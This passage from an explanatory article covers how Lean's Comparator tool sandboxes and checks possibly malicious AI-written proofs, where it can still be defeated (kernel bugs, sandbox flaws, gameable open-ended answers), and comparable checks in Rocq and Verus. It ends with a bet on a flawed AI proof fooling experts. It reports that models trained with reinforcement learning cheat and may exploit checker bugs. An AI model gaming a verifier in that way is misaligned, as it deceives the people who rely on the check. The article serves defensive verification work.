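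Replaying the proofs with `lean4checker` is a useful routine test, and the manual recommends running it automatically as a project changes. But it can't stop a determined attacker, because it runs after the project is built. Lean tactics can run any code, so building a malicious project can compromise the user's computer, and any later check on that computer would be unreliable.

### How Comparator works

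Comparator deals with this by keeping the submitted code away from the program that judges it. Lean FRO developed it for a series of AI mathematics competitions. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package directory, describes the process:

1. Someone the user trusts writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves a gap for the proof. They also list the axioms that the proof may use. They must do this before compiling the submission, because malicious code could otherwise alter the challenge.
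2. Comparator builds the challenge and the submission in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a program can change.
3. Still inside the sandbox, an export program writes out the statements, definitions and proof terms as data. Comparator avoids loading Lean's compiled files directly, because an attacker could craft one to attack the program that opens it.
4. Outside the sandbox, Comparator checks that the theorem in the submission matches the challenge, along with every definition that the statement uses. A proof that changed the meaning of "+" would fail here.
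5. It rejects the submission if the proof uses an axiom that is not on the list.
6. It runs the exported proof through the kernel.

Comparator originally used only Lean's official kernel, so a bug in that kernel could defeat it. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited such a bug, and the Lean Language Reference confirms that the exploit worked even through Comparator. Isolation still helps, since three of the five confirmed soundness bugs in the Lean 4.33.0 release notes did not affect Comparator's users. For proofs that may be malicious, the manual now recommends adding `--paranoid`, which rechecks the result with several kernels. Lean comes with the official kernel, the verified kernels con-leche and con-ron, the partly verified Lean4Lean, and nanoda.

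In February 2026, a user on Lean's forum described checking AI proofs by banning 19 suspicious words and listing the axioms. Johan Commelin, a Mathlib maintainer, replied that Comparator was the recommended way to do this (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). Some benchmarks now depend on it entirely. Reservoir's *Lean Eval* counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the answer.

The sandbox remains a weak point. Comparator's instructions add a restriction to guard against a known vulnerability in the sandboxing software. In December 2025, Jason Rute, who works on AI theorem proving, thought that the rule against compiling a submission before checking it guarded against attacks too sophisticated for the AI of the time (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). Seven months later, AI models were helping people find bugs in the kernel, so it would be unwise to assume now that AI can't carry out such attacks.

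Comparator also can't check whether an answer is acceptable when the challenge leaves it for the solver to fill in. For example, a challenge might ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by requiring the solver to supply a statement equivalent to it. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver could supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Every kernel would accept this proof, so the instructions require another reviewer, who may be a person, for such challenges.

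### Equivalents for Rocq and Verus

In the Rocq forum post *Surveying kernel vulnerabilities via non-proof term ways*, Hu asked whether other proof assistants were vulnerable to malicious tactics in the way Lean is. Hu expected Rocq's design to prevent such problems but did not know its internals well enough to be sure.

Rocq's `Print Assumptions` and coqchk are close equivalents to the middle two levels, and a cautious user should run both. The user can fix the statement in advance by writing it into a trusted module interface and having the kernel check the submitted module against it. The user also has to set up a sandbox. Rechecking with coqchk protects less than running several Lean kernels, because coqchk has shared many of the Rocq kernel's past bugs.

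Verus has no proof term to export, so it has no equivalent of the last two levels. The programmer can keep the specifications in files that the AI cannot edit and then search the rest for markers such as `assume`, which let an assumption stand in for a proof. Vamshi and Yang's results are a reason for caution about using a text search for this. A reviewer who finds every assumption could still miss an exploit of an error in Verus's translation or in Z3, because it would leave no marker. Verus is therefore a much riskier choice than Lean for code from an author who might attack the checker, unless someone also reviews the code itself.

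### A bet on whether a flawed proof will fool experts

In September 2026 two specialists bet $256, with the winnings going to charity, on whether a flawed AI-written Lean proof would fool experts within a year. One researches formal methods and has worked in computer security. The other writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. The security researcher wins if all of the following happen:

- An AI-written proof that passes Comparator appears in public.
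- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it on Lean's forum.
- They need at least 48 hours to discover that it exploits a bug or proves a subtly wrong statement.

The security researcher's main argument is that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean, and that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. As models improve, their exploits will become harder to recognise. The researcher also points out that attackers have repeatedly found weaknesses nobody had considered, including some that depend on the physics of memory chips.

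The Lean programmer agrees that models will cheat and that Lean has more soundness bugs, but doubts that an exploit could stay hidden for two days. Any attack on the kernel has to pass through the exported file, which contains only data and cannot run code. Experts can load that data into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it with tools the attacker did not plan for. For example, Lean's front end rejects the faulty definition in the false Collatz disproof when someone writes it as ordinary source code. A program could run this test on every definition in a suspicious proof.

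The Lean programmer is more worried about a small exploit buried in an enormous proof, and proofs of that size now exist. Nobody could read the Riemann proof in 48 hours, so experts would have to rely on automatic tests. These are good at catching malformed definitions, but not well-formed ones that mean the wrong thing. The security researcher's best chance is probably a result that needs many new definitions, because Mathlib would then have no trusted statement to compare it with. The programmer admits to having thought little about mistakes in the trusted statement.

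Both say that a win for the security researcher would indicate serious misalignment and an urgent need to strengthen Lean. That conclusion would be fair if the proof exploited a bug, but a subtly wrong statement could be an honest mistake, and would reveal more about how people review definitions than about the model's behaviour. A win for the Lean programmer would be weaker evidence, because the programmer wins if experts quickly catch every flawed proof, if nobody posts one, or if a flawed proof fools everyone until after September 2027.
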